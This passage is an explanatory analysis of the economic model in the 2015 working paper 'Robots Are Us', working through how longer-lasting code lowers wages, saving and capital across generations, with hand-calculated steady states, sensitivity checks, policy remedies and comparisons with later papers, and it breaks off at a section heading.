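# The economic model in "Robots Are Us" by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs (2015)

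## The paper and the economy it imagines

*Robots Are Us: Some Economics of Human Replacement* (2015) is an economics working paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and Guillermo LaGarda, all then at Boston University, and Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University. They ask whether machines that replace workers could leave people too poor to buy what the machines make. They build a small artificial economy, solve it on a computer, and find that this can happen. Under some conditions, a permanent improvement in technology can leave later generations worse off than if it had never happened, an outcome economists call immiserating growth.

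The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organization that circulates economists' drafts before peer review, issued the paper in February 2015. The authors revised it in March 2016, October 2018 and January 2019, and the Inter-American Development Bank published its own edition, *Robots Are Us* (2017). In a December curriculum vitae, Benzell (2019) still lists it as a working paper, with "Automation" instead of "Replacement" in the subtitle. About a decade after the paper was written, Kotlikoff reported in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that one journal after another had rejected it as too conjectural.

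The idea came out of an earlier paper by two of the four. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy in which everyone starts adult life unskilled. The young save part of their wages and put the savings into machines and into their own training. Machines do the same work as the unskilled young, while skilled older people become more productive when machines improve. In the worked example the machines suddenly become ten times as efficient. The wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53 at once and then settles at 2.03, because each generation of young people now has less to invest and so hands the next one an economy with fewer machines and fewer skills. Total output still ends up higher than it began, at 22.66 against 18.11. Yet every generation loses except the one that already owned machines and skills when the improvement arrived. (Anyone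 rerunning the example should set the exponent on machines and unskilled labour to 0.6. The text gives 0.5, which does not reproduce the table.)

*Robots Are Us* keeps the 2012 model's mechanism, in which low wages lead to low saving and so to less equipment, but changes who competes with whom. In the January 2019 revision, which explains the difference most clearly, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2019) say that equipment no longer takes the young worker's job. Equipment and software are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Today's programmers instead compete with the durable software that earlier programmers wrote. A companion paper by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, stays closer to the 2012 model, treating robots as capital that can directly replace young workers.

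### One life in two periods

"Robots Are Us" uses an overlapping generations model. People live for two periods of roughly 30 years each, working and saving in the first and living off their savings in the second. For example, a woman might earn 100 in her first period, spend 80 and save 20. She is retired for the whole of the second period, spends the 20 plus interest, and dies with nothing left. During her retirement, the next generation works, spends and saves in the same way.

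The young save a fixed share of their income, called the saving propensity and written φ (phi), which is 0.2 in the paper's central example. This share doesn't depend on the interest rate because the paper assumes logarithmic preferences. That keeps the arithmetic simple, since total saving is proportional to young people's incomes and depends only on them.

In Kotlikoff's words, people "work when young and play pickleball when old". The old consume everything they own and leave no bequests, so the next period's equipment is whatever today's young have paid for out of their earnings. In the March 2016 revision, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues call this selfishness essential to their result, because parents who cared about their descendants would pass some of the gains from better technology down to them.

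### Workers and products

Some people in this economy are high-tech workers, who can write code or work in services. The rest are low-tech workers, who can work only in services. Benzell and colleagues' examples are artists, musicians, priests, astrologers and psychologists. The number of each kind of worker never changes. High-tech workers can move freely between coding and services, so the two jobs must pay them the same.

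The economy also has two products, goods and services. Firms make goods from physical capital and code, and people can either consume goods or keep them as capital for the next period. Services, such as therapy sessions, come from labour alone and are consumed immediately, so all investment must come from goods. Later versions of the paper call the two products corn and prayer. In the central example, people spend half their money on each.

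In its simplest form the recipe for goods is

Y = √(K × A)

where Y is the output of goods, K is capital and A is the stock of code. With 4 units of capital and 9 of code, firms make 6 units of goods. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 12. Doubling the code alone, to 18, raises output only to about 8.5, and code with no capital at all makes nothing. To make the recipe less abstract, Benzell and colleagues describe a firm that sells good chess moves. It can improve its moves by writing a better program, which is more code, or by renting more computing time to search through positions, which is more capital. Each helps, but piling up one without the other helps less and less.

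The square root is a special case of a more general formula:

Y = D × [α × K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α) × A^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here D is the overall productivity of the sector, α (alpha) is the weight on capital, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap one input for the other. If the price of code rises 1 percent relative to that of capital, firms cut the amount of code they use per unit of capital by about ε percent. An elasticity near zero means firms use the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, where extra engines are useless without extra bodies. With an infinite elasticity, firms can replace one input with the other at a constant rate. The central example has an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which each input keeps a constant share of the sector's revenue. When α is one half and D is 1, the formula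 simplifies to the square root above, and each input receives half the revenue.

Services follow the same general formula, with the two kinds of labour in place of capital and code. The Cobb-Douglas form is S = √(H × G), where H is the number of high-tech workers in services and G is the number of low-tech workers, so producing services requires both kinds. In the central example, the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite, which gives S = ½H + ½G. A programmer who becomes a priest is then exactly as productive as a low-tech worker in the same job, and all workers earn the same wage.

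The formula for producing goods does not include labour. People contribute to this production only by writing code, and whether that role lasts depends on how much code the economy needs them to write.

### Code that outlasts its writers

Benzell and colleagues use "code" to mean software and, more broadly, any rules and instructions that let capital produce goods. They measure it by usefulness rather than number of lines, since a shorter program is often better. Programmers add to the stock of code, as do people who correct machine-learning systems or design better learning algorithms. The paper quotes Astro Teller of Google on the workers who supervised projects such as Google Maps. Each correction goes into the system and makes the same problem slightly less frequent, so the workers gradually eliminate their own jobs. In the United States, computer and mathematical occupations received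 about 5.5 percent of all wages in 2013, and Benzell and colleagues believe the share going to code in their broad sense was much larger.

The stock of code changes from one period to the next by this rule:

A(t) = δ × A(t−1) + z × H(t)

A(t) is the code available in period t, and A(t−1) is the stock one period earlier. H(t) is the number of high-tech workers who write code in period t, excluding those in services, and z is how much new code each of them produces. The code retention rate, δ (delta), is the share of one period's code that is still usable in the next. This surviving code is called legacy code.

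Suppose coders write 10 units of new code in every generation. If δ is zero, the stock is always 10. If δ then rises to 0.7, the next generation inherits 7 units and writes 10, which makes 17. The one after inherits 11.9 and has 21.9. The stock keeps rising towards 33.3, where the 10 new units exactly replace the 30 percent that goes out of use. At that point, 70 percent of the code in use comes from people who have retired or died. This example assumes a fixed number of coders. In the central simulation, high-tech workers leave coding as the stock builds up, and the stock rises by only a little more than half.

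Much of the argument depends on the rule adding old and new code together, which makes them perfect substitutes. A firm with 7 units of surviving code and 10 of new code is in the same position as a firm with 17 new units. Young coders, unlike young priests, are therefore selling something that the previous generation has already supplied.

Benzell and colleagues illustrate this with Junior, the world computer chess champion of 2013. Junior can beat any living person and perhaps anyone who will ever live, so its existing code has largely put new chess programmers out of business. The 2019 revision narrows the claim to programmers whose business is beating humans at chess. This is fair, because anyone trying to write a program that could beat Junior still had work to do. People often want new code because it does something old code can't, but a model that simply adds the two together can represent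 that difference only as a larger quantity of the same code.

The main simulations set δ at 0.7, so 30 percent of the code stock goes out of use in each generation. In the later versions, Benzell and colleagues take a generation to be 30 to 40 years and calculate that a typical company would replace about 1 percent of its code each year, which implies very durable software. In the same footnote, they note that American tax rules give licensed software a useful life of 3 years and let companies write off software made in-house or to order over 15. If code disappeared on either schedule, none of it would survive a 30-year period and δ would be zero. They also cite programs more than 50 years old that still run in older nuclear reactors, and they concede that the true rate is unclear. Tax lives are accounting conventions and the reactor programs are a few old cases, so neither is good evidence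 of how long software typically stays useful, and the 0.7 is best read as an illustration. It looks more plausible for code in the broad sense, since a method can survive many rewrites of the program that carries it out. The 2019 version also connects a high δ with systems that can retrain themselves when conditions change.

Code in the main model lasts, but nobody copies it. It is rival, meaning that only one firm can use a piece of code at a time. It is also excludable, meaning that its owner can charge for its use. Coders earn their pay both by renting out new code and by selling the rights to its future use. Benzell and colleagues defend the assumption that code is rival as reasonable where each application needs specially adapted software, although most people think of software as something that can be copied for nothing. They treat copying separately.

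### What the authors leave out, and the experiment they run

Firms in this economy cannot make goods the old way, with workers and equipment but no code. Benzell and colleagues expect that if firms could, the economy would at some point switch abruptly to robotic production. Goods production also needs no direct human input, and they write that adding some "would not materially alter the qualitative nature of our findings". In the 2016 revision, they add that they do not let a growing stock of code raise productivity in general, because they regard that kind of growth as well understood. They also say that dividing life into more than two periods would not change the results in kind.

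The February 2015 paper contains no simulation to back these assurances. According to its introduction, section 8 covers possible extensions, but section 8 is the conclusion. The omission of labour from goods production most needed a test. If goods required some workers alongside capital and code, more code would, for a given amount of capital, tend to make those workers more productive and raise their wages. That might only soften the fall in wages found in the paper, but we can't tell by how much without a simulation.

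The experiment starts with the economy in a steady state, where conditions repeat period after period, and with δ at zero. Code then lasts only as long as the generation that wrote it, and goods production is an ordinary mixture of capital and current labour. Next, δ jumps permanently to 0.7. "Robots Are Us" suggests the invention of the silicon chip as an example of such an event. Coders write no faster than before, and the formulas for goods and services stay the same. From that moment everyone correctly foresees the path of wages, prices and interest rates. To find that path, Benzell and colleagues first compute the steady states before and after the change. They then guess how capital and code move from one to the other, work out what people would earn, save and buy along the way, and correct the guess until supply matches demand in every period.

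## How longer-lasting code lowers wages, saving and capital

### What a coder sells

While δ is zero, coders earn only the rent on their new code. Once code lasts, they can sell the future rights as well, and Benzell and colleagues write a coder's pay as

w = z × (m + δ × p)

Here z is the amount of code each coder writes, m is the rent on a unit of code for one period, and p is the price of a unit that will still work in the next period. A share δ of new code will still work then, so the future rights to each new unit sell for δ × p.

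The price of code, like the price of a share, depends on what the owner expects to collect. Someone who pays p for a surviving unit receives one period's rent and then still has δ of a unit to sell. This has to match what the same money would earn in capital, so p × (1 + r) = m + δ × p, where r is the interest rate over a whole 30-year period. Rearranging gives

p = m / (1 + r − δ)

This formula comes from the later versions of the paper. The general formula printed in February 2015 has an extra factor of δ, which Benzell and colleagues had removed by March 2016. With the extra δ, long-run wages in the central example would fall by about 32 percent. The 2015 paper reports a 44 percent fall, so the mistake seems to have been in the text and not in the simulation.

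A rise in δ immediately raises the pay for coding. High-tech workers move from services to coding until the two jobs pay the same again. With fewer people supplying services, the price of services rises. In the central example, all workers earn the same wage, so low-tech workers get the same raise.

### One good generation

Benzell and colleagues report mostly percentage changes. We calculated the levels in the table from their equations, for an economy with one unit of each kind of worker. Wages are in units of goods. The last column compares each generation's lifetime welfare with that of people who lived before the change.

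| Generation | Share of high-tech workers who code | Code | Capital | Wage | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 67% | 0.67 | 0.060 | 0.150 | – |
| First | 73% | 0.73 | 0.060 | 0.174 | +14% |
| Second | 39% | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.137 | +3% |
| Third | 33% | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.113 | −5% |
| Long run | 30% | 1.01 | 0.021 | 0.085 | −17% |

The first generation's raise comes entirely from selling future rights. The rent on code falls from 0.150 to 0.144 because more coders are writing for the same amount of equipment. Selling the rights adds 0.030, which brings pay to 0.174, 16 percent more than before. The 16 percent raise and the 14 percent gain in welfare both match the published results.

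The next generation inherits 70 percent of that code, and the rent drops to 0.115. Many who would have been coders now work in services, which pushes the price of services back down. In the long run everyone still has a job, but only about 30 percent of high-tech workers write code, just enough to replace what goes out of use.

Wages fall below their old level by the second generation, but its members are still slightly better off over their lifetimes because they retire when interest rates are high and services are cheap. The first people to be worse off overall start work about 60 years after the improvement.

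"Robots Are Us" describes people who were already old when δ rose as "essentially unaffected". That is true of the measure it uses, which gives retirement only a fifth of the weight in a lifetime. Their savings earn a little more interest, but services suddenly cost 16 percent more, so by our calculation they can buy about 4 or 5 percent less in retirement than they otherwise would have.

### Old code takes part of the savings

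A raise for the young should be good for investment, since they save a fixed share of whatever they earn. In this economy capital starts to shrink anyway. The reason is in the saving equation:

K(t+1) = φ × I(t) − δ × p(t) × A(t)

I(t) is the total income of the young in period t, and φ × I(t) is what they save. K(t+1) is the capital available in the next period. The last term is the value of all the code that will survive until then. The old will be dead by that time, so the young must buy the code with their savings and can spend only the remainder on capital.

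Before the change, the young save 0.060, all of which becomes capital. The first generation after the change saves more, about 0.070, but spends 0.022 of it on claims to code. That leaves 0.048 for capital, which therefore falls by a fifth during the boom.

The extra saving could not have covered the purchase of the rights to future use of the code. Suppose those rights rise in value by 0.01 per unit of code. The two groups of workers each earn 0.01 more and save a fifth of it, so total saving rises by 0.004. Buying the rights to all 0.73 units of code costs an extra 0.0073. In the January 2019 revision, Benzell and colleagues prove the same point in a simpler, one-product economy. Coders save only a fraction of what their new code is worth, while savers must buy all the surviving code, so a positive price for code reduces investment.

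A young priest who gets a raise spends 80 percent of it, half of that on goods, although goods production has barely grown. In the first period people consume about 0.221 units of goods but firms make only 0.209, and the difference comes out of the capital stock. Benzell and colleagues suggest thinking of durable code as future labour income that the young can spend early.

Less equipment makes code less useful, which lowers the rent on code and therefore coders' wages. Lower wages reduce saving, which reduces equipment further. In the long run the young save 0.034, down from 0.060, of which 0.013 still goes into old code. About two-thirds of the total fall in capital comes from lower saving and one-third from money diverted into code.

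Workers lose in the long run because capital falls. If the long-run economy had its 1.01 units of code but still had the original 0.060 of capital, the same formulas would give a wage of about 0.158, slightly more than workers earned before code became durable.

In the 2015 paper's model, people become too poor to pay for the next generation's equipment, so there are fewer goods to sell. The abstract's claim that smart machines "undermine their customer base" therefore does not mean that goods go unsold. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, distinguishes two ways the economy could shrink. In one, income shifts to owners who already have all they want, demand collapses and machines stand idle. In the other, which Imas takes from "Robots Are Us", low wages slowly wear down the capital stock. Imas thinks the conditions for negative growth are probably too extreme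 to hold in practice, partly because people keep finding new things to want. That is a good reply to the argument about idle machines, but not to the one about low wages, because new wants don't restore the savings of the young.

### The long run, solved by hand

We calculated the two steady states ourselves with a little algebra, using the equations in the October 2018 revision by Benzell and colleagues. Finding the path between them requires a computer. The central example has one unit of high-tech labour and one of low-tech labour, and both earn the wage w.

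Start with saving. The young earn 2w in total and save a fifth of it, which must equal the value of capital and surviving code:

K + δ × p × A = 0.4 × w

Next, goods. In a steady state the capital stock stays the same, so people consume everything firms make. The young spend 1.6w, half of it on goods. The old spend their savings plus interest, 0.4w × (1 + r), and again half goes on goods. Adding the two gives

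Y = w × (1 + 0.2 × r)

Now let x stand for √(K/A), which is high when equipment is plentiful compared with code. Because Y = √(K × A), the rent on code is m = 0.5x and the interest rate is r = 0.5/x. Dividing the saving equation by the goods equation removes w. After substituting for r and p, one unknown is left:

0.4 / (1 + 0.5δ / (0.5 + (1 − δ)x)) = x + 0.1

When δ is zero, the left side is 0.4, so x is 0.3. When δ is 0.7, trial and error gives x ≈ 0.143, which makes both sides about 0.243.

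The wage depends on m + δ × p, where m is the rent and δ × p is the value of the future rights. This sum is 0.150 at the start. In the long run it falls to about 0.085, of which 0.0716 is rent and 0.0132 is the value of the future rights.

The amount of code depends on how many high-tech workers write it rather than work in services. People spend w × (1 + 0.2r) on services, the same as on goods, and all of it goes to service workers as wages, so there must be 1 + 0.2r service workers. One unit of these is low-tech workers, so 0.2r are high-tech. This is 0.333 at first and 0.698 later, which leaves 0.667 and then 0.302 to write code. Dividing the number who write code by 1 − δ, the share of code that each generation has to replace, gives the stock of code. Capital is x² times that stock.

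| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.7 | Change by hand | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage, in goods | 0.150 | 0.085 | −43% | −44% |
| Code | 0.667 | 1.006 | +51% | over +50% |
| Capital | 0.0600 | 0.0206 | −66% | −65% |
| Interest rate per period | 1.67 | 3.49 | +109% | +110% |
| Output of goods | 0.200 | 0.144 | −28% | −28% |
| Output of services | 0.667 | 0.849 | +27% | +27% |

The agreement is close enough to be confident that these are the equations behind the published simulation. An economy with more code can make fewer goods because making goods requires both code and capital. Here, code rises by half, but capital falls by two-thirds.

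In the 2019 revision, Benzell and colleagues defend the 20 percent saving rate against the concern that it was chosen to produce the result. They argue that if saving were unrealistically low, capital would be scarce and its return very high. They convert the initial return of 1.66 over 30 years to 1.02 percent a year, far below estimates for the United States. The conversion is wrong, because a sum that grows from 1 to 2.66 in 30 years earns about 3.3 percent a year. Capital may still be more plentiful in the example than in the real economy, but by a smaller margin than they claim. After the change, the return rises to about 5.1 percent a year.

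### Is the economy 28 percent poorer or 4 percent?

"Robots Are Us" (2015) reports that national income ends up 28 percent lower, while the 2018 revision reports a 4.2 percent fall for the same simulation. The figures differ only because they are in different units.

"Robots Are Us" measures income in units of goods. The price of a unit of services falls 43 percent, from 0.30 to 0.17 units of goods, because the people who provide services earn 43 percent less. So although people get 27 percent more services, the total value of those services falls 28 percent, as does goods output.

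In 2018, Benzell and colleagues adjusted for the lower price of services. Since people spend half their money on services, the right price index is the square root of that price. The cost of living falls to √0.566, or 0.752, of what it was. Income of 0.720 then buys as much as 0.958 did before, which is the 4.2 percent fall. With the same correction, wages fall by 24.8 percent instead of 43 percent.

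The March 2016 revision has a third set of figures, with income down 13 percent and wages down 32 percent. These would be about right if services made up a third of spending, but in this example they make up half. The 2018 figures are the right ones for living standards. Investment, though, depends on the wage measured in goods, because capital consists of goods and cheaper services, such as therapy, don't help anyone buy a machine.

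Even a correct figure for national income doesn't show most of the harm, because it adds together people at different stages of life. By our calculation, the young consume 43 percent less of the goods and the old only 5 percent less. "Robots Are Us" says that both consume 28 percent less, but that is the fall in the total. It can't be the fall for each group, because the paper also says that the young go from consuming 1.5 times as much as the old to 0.9 times as much. The young get no more services than before, so the whole increase in services goes to the old, who consume 68 percent more of them.

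In the long run, each person can buy about 25 percent less in youth and about 27 percent more in retirement than someone born before the change. People in the model put four times as much weight on the first half of life, so the gain doesn't make up for the loss. Benzell and colleagues calculate that the overall effect is as bad as losing 16.5 percent of consumption throughout life in the original economy, which the 2015 paper rounds to 17 percent. This welfare loss is calculated from what people consume, so it doesn't depend on whether income is measured in goods or adjusted for prices.

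Workers also receive a smaller share of national income, which falls from 75 to 57 percent. At the start they get all the revenue from services, which is half of income, and half the revenue from goods, which is another quarter. In the long run a quarter of income still goes to code, but only 30 percent of the code is new, so the writers of new code collect 7.5 percent of national income in rent and the owners of legacy code collect 17.5 percent. Also counting what coders earn by selling future rights to their code raises labour's long-run share only to about 59 percent.

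## Which assumptions decide whether later generations gain or lose

### How much the young save

The long-run loss of about 17 percent assumes that the young save a fifth of their income. In the October 2018 revision, Benzell and colleagues rerun the simulation, changing only the saving propensity, to 0.85. Real national income ends 16.8 percent higher than before the technological change. Capital still falls by 35.8 percent and wages by 2.2 percent, but the interest rate rises 78 percent, and people who save most of their income earn a lot of interest.

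Solving the steady-state equations for other saving propensities shows that later generations break even at a propensity of about 0.48. They gain about 1 percent at 0.5 and lose about 1 percent at 0.45.

In this model φ also measures how much people care about retirement. When φ is 0.85, retirement counts nearly six times as much as working life. Part of the improvement at high values of φ therefore comes from giving more weight to retirement, when people benefit from high interest rates.

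Low values of φ look more realistic. Before the change, capital earns about 3.3 percent a year when φ is 0.2, 1.8 percent at the break-even point and 1.1 percent when φ is 0.85. The last rate is close to the figure that Benzell and colleagues consider far too low for the United States. In January 2019 they added that real people probably save a smaller share of their wages when interest rates rise, because each unit saved then buys more in retirement. That would make losses more likely.

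The 2018 revision also starts from a milder case and changes one assumption at a time. In that case, φ is 0.5, δ rises from 0 to only 0.5, and services need both kinds of worker. The table gives the long-run percentage change in welfare.

| Assumption | High-tech workers | Low-tech workers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −1.0 | +18.8 |
| Low saving (φ = 0.1) | −22.4 | +0.8 |
| High saving (φ = 0.9) | +10.5 | +26.5 |
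| Capital and code harder to swap (ε = 0.8) | −9.3 | +13.6 |
| Capital and code easy to swap (ε = 10) | +31.4 | +43.2 |
| Three-quarters of spending on goods | −17.3 | +19.2 |
| A quarter of spending on goods | +6.9 | +12.7 |
| Workers interchangeable in services | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Coders also become 50 percent more productive | +21.0 | +45.2 |

(The row for ε = 10 isn't strictly comparable, because δ rises to 0.7 there.)

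None of these rows shows both groups losing. Everyone loses in the central example, but it uses the most pessimistic assumptions in the range. In it, people save little, code lasts a long time, and the two kinds of worker are interchangeable.

### Whether code can replace equipment

If capital and code were perfect substitutes, an extra unit of code would add the same amount to output however much code already existed, so the rent on code would never fall. Coders' pay wouldn't fall either, because they could sell the future rights to their work. The row for ε = 10 is close to this case. Capital drops by 87 percent in the long run, but both groups still gain because code does most of what equipment used to do.

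At the opposite extreme, firms must use capital and code in fixed proportions. Benzell and colleagues work this out in 2019 for an economy with one product, where everybody writes code. Once there is more code than the equipment can use, extra code is worthless, so coders earn nothing and save nothing. The next period has no capital, and production stops for good. The economy escapes this only if

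α × φ × D > 1 / (1 − δ)

where α is the weight on capital and D is productivity. With δ at 0.7, the left side has to exceed 3.3. If it is 2, code becomes too plentiful two periods after the change and production stops one period later. Nobody should expect an actual economy to stop like this, but the formula makes it clear that higher saving, higher productivity and less durable code all reduce the danger.

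### Programmers can end up earning less than priests

Low-tech workers lose in the central example because a programmer who moves into services can replace them perfectly. In another simulation from February 2015, Benzell and colleagues use the square-root formula for services, which requires both kinds of worker. They set φ at 0.7 and choose the numbers of workers so that everyone starts on the same wage.

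When δ rises to 0.7, high-tech workers leave services for coding and their pay jumps by 43 percent. Low-tech workers' pay rises by only 10 percent because they have fewer high-tech colleagues in services. Later, programmers return to services, which makes low-tech workers more productive. About 68 percent of high-tech workers end up in services, compared with 50 percent at the start. In the long run, high-tech pay is 14 percent lower and low-tech pay is 17 percent higher, measured in goods.

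National income in this case must have risen by 17 percent, although the 2015 text describes a 17 percent decline. Low-tech workers receive half the revenue from services, and people spend half their money on services, so low-tech pay is always a quarter of national income. The 2018 text correctly describes a rise.

In the 2018 version, high-tech pay ends 18.1 percent lower and low-tech pay 10.8 percent higher after adjusting for prices. But the equations imply that the price of services ends less than 1 percent above its old level, so the adjustment should hardly change the pay figures. Because of this inconsistency, the 2015 figures are the better guide.

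The same assumption about services greatly changes the central example. If φ is 0.2 and δ rises to 0.7, but there is one worker of each kind and services need both, high-tech workers lose about 24 percent and low-tech workers gain about 12 percent in the model's equations. Low saving and durable code are enough to hurt programmers, but they hurt everyone only if programmers also compete closely with other workers for the remaining jobs.

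Training more programmers wouldn't change their pay, measured in goods, in this model. Their pay depends only on the ratio of capital to code, which in the Cobb-Douglas case doesn't depend on how many workers of each kind there are. The people who stay in low-tech work would earn more.

### Tastes and faster coding

Benzell and colleagues test what happens if people come to prefer the products that machines make. They raise the share of spending on goods from a half to three-quarters when δ rises, and national income, measured in goods, ends 48 percent lower. More people write code, which leaves more legacy code to compete with their successors. People also consume goods that they would otherwise have invested, and weaker demand for services holds down wages.

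Most of this fall has little to do with durable code, because the equations give a 44 percent fall when tastes change and δ stays at zero. The simulation therefore mainly shows the harm when people consume more of the product that the economy also needs for investment.

A rise in z, the amount of code each coder writes, is much better for later generations than a rise in δ. If z rises by half in the central economy while δ stays at zero, coders eventually earn and save 50 percent more. Their saving finances 50 percent more capital, so capital grows in proportion to code. Goods output also rises by half, and interest rates return to their original level. When δ rises instead, the next generation has to buy the old code and compete with it.

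### Would families save more?

A single household that lived forever would adjust its saving to the interest rate instead of saving a fixed share of its income. If the interest rate rose above the rate at which the household discounted the future, it would gain by consuming less now and more later. It would keep adding capital until the interest rate fell back to its old level.

This removes the long-run loss. If the interest rate in the central example returned to 1.67 per period, the ratio of capital to code would return to its old value. Coders would then earn the old rent plus the value of future rights, for a total 36 percent higher than before the change instead of 43 percent lower. Parents who cared enough about their descendants would act like this household. In the overlapping generations model, people not yet born would benefit from more equipment but cannot pay today's young to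 save for them.

Benzell and colleagues reply that the evidence against such family ties is "very strong", citing four studies from the 1990s, all by Kotlikoff with co-authors. Such evidence can show that families don't pool their resources like one immortal household. That isn't enough to support the model, which also rules out ordinary bequests, because even partial bequests would offset some of the fall in saving.

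But long planning horizons don't guarantee that capital will grow. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that plan over an infinite future but can't insure themselves against losing their skills. Automation lowers both capital and consumption in an adverse scenario, and raises both in a scenario with stronger productivity gains. The adverse scenario assumes that automation makes old equipment obsolete, roughly tripling the rate at which capital wears out, and that much of the profit goes to owners outside the household sector. Capital falls there for different reasons than in "Robots Are Us", so the result doesn't answer the objection about families. Using American data on AI adoption, investment and share ownership, Bayraktar places the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

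### Taxing the winners and investing the money

If people save too little, a government can save on their behalf. "Robots Are Us" proposes taxing the workers who gain from the improvement in technology and investing the proceeds. This would stop capital from falling and create a fund that could pay workers a basic stipend as wages declined. The 2018 version keeps the proposal and specifies that the tax would fall on high-skilled workers, but neither version simulates the policy.

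A rough calculation from the central example's equations suggests that a tax of about 5 percent of the first generation's income, placed in a fund that invests in equipment, would keep capital at its old level. The fund could reinvest a little of its interest at first and then pay the rest to the young. Wages would settle at about 0.152, just above the original 0.150, and each worker would also receive a stipend of about 0.027. The first generation would still be better off than its parents. Much of the benefit comes from correcting a shortage of capital that existed before code became durable, so a fund like this would raise later incomes even if code's durability, δ, never changed.

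Sachs and colleagues simulate a remedy in their model of robots that replace young workers. The output from each unit invested in robots rises from 1.25 to 2, and wages fall by about 21 percent. The government taxes retirees' capital income at about 70 percent and gives the money to the young, which restores their old income and therefore their saving. Retirees still receive about 1.31 for each unit they saved, more than the 1.25 they would have received without the improvement, so every generation gains. The tax doesn't make people save less in this model because it assumes logarithmic preferences, though a 70 percent tax normally would.

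Benzell and colleagues warn against trying to raise wages by restricting the supply of labour, for example with a higher minimum wage, because total pay would fall and so would saving. This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that people place no value on free time.

### Who else could pay for the machines?

In the one-product version of the model by Sachs and colleagues, later generations lose if

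ε / (1 − ε) > saving propensity

Here ε is capital's share of income in traditional production, not the elasticity of substitution. If that share is a third, the left side is 0.5, so any saving propensity below 0.5 leads to losses. This threshold is, by coincidence, close to the break-even point of 0.48 in "Robots Are Us".

In their version with two products, small improvements in robots lower welfare, but sufficiently good robots take over the whole automatable sector and make human services scarce and expensive. Wages, saving and investment can then all grow without limit. With the parameters of their first simulation, this requires an output of about 7.6 per unit of robots, compared with the 2 that they simulate. Robots in that version need only capital. "Robots Are Us" lacks this possibility because production also needs code, and the fixed number of coders limits the stock of code as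 long as δ is below 1.

In both models, only the young save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. They treat AI as artificial labour that people can own and accumulate, and they let its owners save part of their income. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from capital and artificial labour income cover the investment that further automation requires.

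"Robots Are Us" rules out breakaway by assuming that capital and legacy code belong to old people who consume everything they have, which is a serious limitation. In the long run of the central example, owners receive about 43 percent of national income and add nothing to the next generation's savings. If owners, or the companies they hold, reinvested a good part of this income, lower wages would reduce the capital stock much less. Workers might still not benefit. In Edhan and Hellman's model, accumulating artificial labour lowers total labour income when the artificial labour substitutes closely enough for people.

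Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, keeps two generations and retirement saving but reaches a more hopeful result. In that model, better AI raises wages unless AI can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. The results differ largely because Yango's firms combine workers, equipment and AI, so better AI can make the remaining workers more productive, whereas in "Robots Are Us" nobody works alongside the code.

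### Do the facts fit?

Labour's share of American income fell by between 4.9 and 6.0 percentage points from 1975 to 2014, on three measures reported by Benzell and colleagues. Software grew from almost nothing in 1960 to more than 1.5 percent of the country's fixed assets. Both trends fit the model, but the fall in labour's share is weak evidence for it because, as Benzell and colleagues acknowledge, other economists attribute the fall to cheaper or more abundant capital, or to rising property values.

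Capital per worker is a more direct test, since the long-run loss depends on it. It grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1985, then shrank by about 0.5 percent a year from 2011 until the paper was written. That decline covers only a few years after a deep recession and could have many causes.

Real interest rates fell for decades after the mid-1980s, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the model. In its central example, the return on capital rises. Falling rates in the model would mean that equipment was becoming more plentiful relative to code, but workers become poorer when equipment becomes scarcer relative to code.

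Benzell and colleagues answer with an idea from Benzell and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Besides capital, code and ordinary labour, firms may need another input that digital technology has made scarce and that they can't easily get more of. This shortage would hold down the return on capital. The authors write that adding this input to the model would make interest rates fall and leave their other qualitative results intact, but they don't run the simulation.

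Another possible explanation comes from Yango's model, in which better AI raises the return on capital but longer lives lower it, because people save more for a longer retirement. Both could be happening at once, with ageing hiding the effect of AI. This would reconcile "Robots Are Us" with the interest rates, but it would also somewhat weaken the paper's gloomy conclusion, since more saving for retirement amounts to a higher φ.

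The paper's data end before the recent surge in AI investment. Yango cites about $286 billion of private American investment in AI in 2025, and says spending on AI computing grew more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. But in the paper's central example, capital shrinks during the technology boom. The comparison isn't decisive, because one period of the model lasts about 30 years and spending on AI equipment could displace other investment. So far, though, people don't appear to be consuming money that would otherwise have been invested in machines.

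### When people aren't the only coders

"Robots Are Us" assumes that only people write new code. AI systems now write code too, and the effect on wages depends on whether they need a paid programmer to do it.

An AI tool that helps a programmer write more code raises z, which is good for later generations, but code that produces more code by itself acts like a rise in the retention rate, δ. If each surviving unit of code produces another 0.2 units per generation, owned by whoever owns the original, a retention rate of 0.7 works like one of 0.84. In the central example, the long-run fall in wages, measured in goods, then grows from 43 to about 52 percent, and the welfare loss grows from 17 to about 21 percent. Only about 17 percent of high-tech workers write code, compared with 30 percent when people write all of it. If each surviving unit produced more than about 0.43 new ones, the stock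 of code would grow forever and the economy would have no steady state.

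## What changes when code can be copied or firms can choose their technique

The main model treats code as rival, like a forklift that two warehouses can't use at the same time. But two warehouses can run the same inventory program without slowing each other down, so the program is non-rival. It is still excludable if its owner can use copyright, patents or secrecy to stop warehouses without a licence from using it. If anyone can use the program, it is non-excludable as well as non-rival, which makes it a public good.

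In the October 2018 revision, Benzell and colleagues compare private code that one firm uses at a time, private code that its writers license to every firm, and code that becomes public one period after someone writes it. Code might become public because a government requires it to be open source, people pirate it, or competitors reverse-engineer it.

### What a new firm gets for its money

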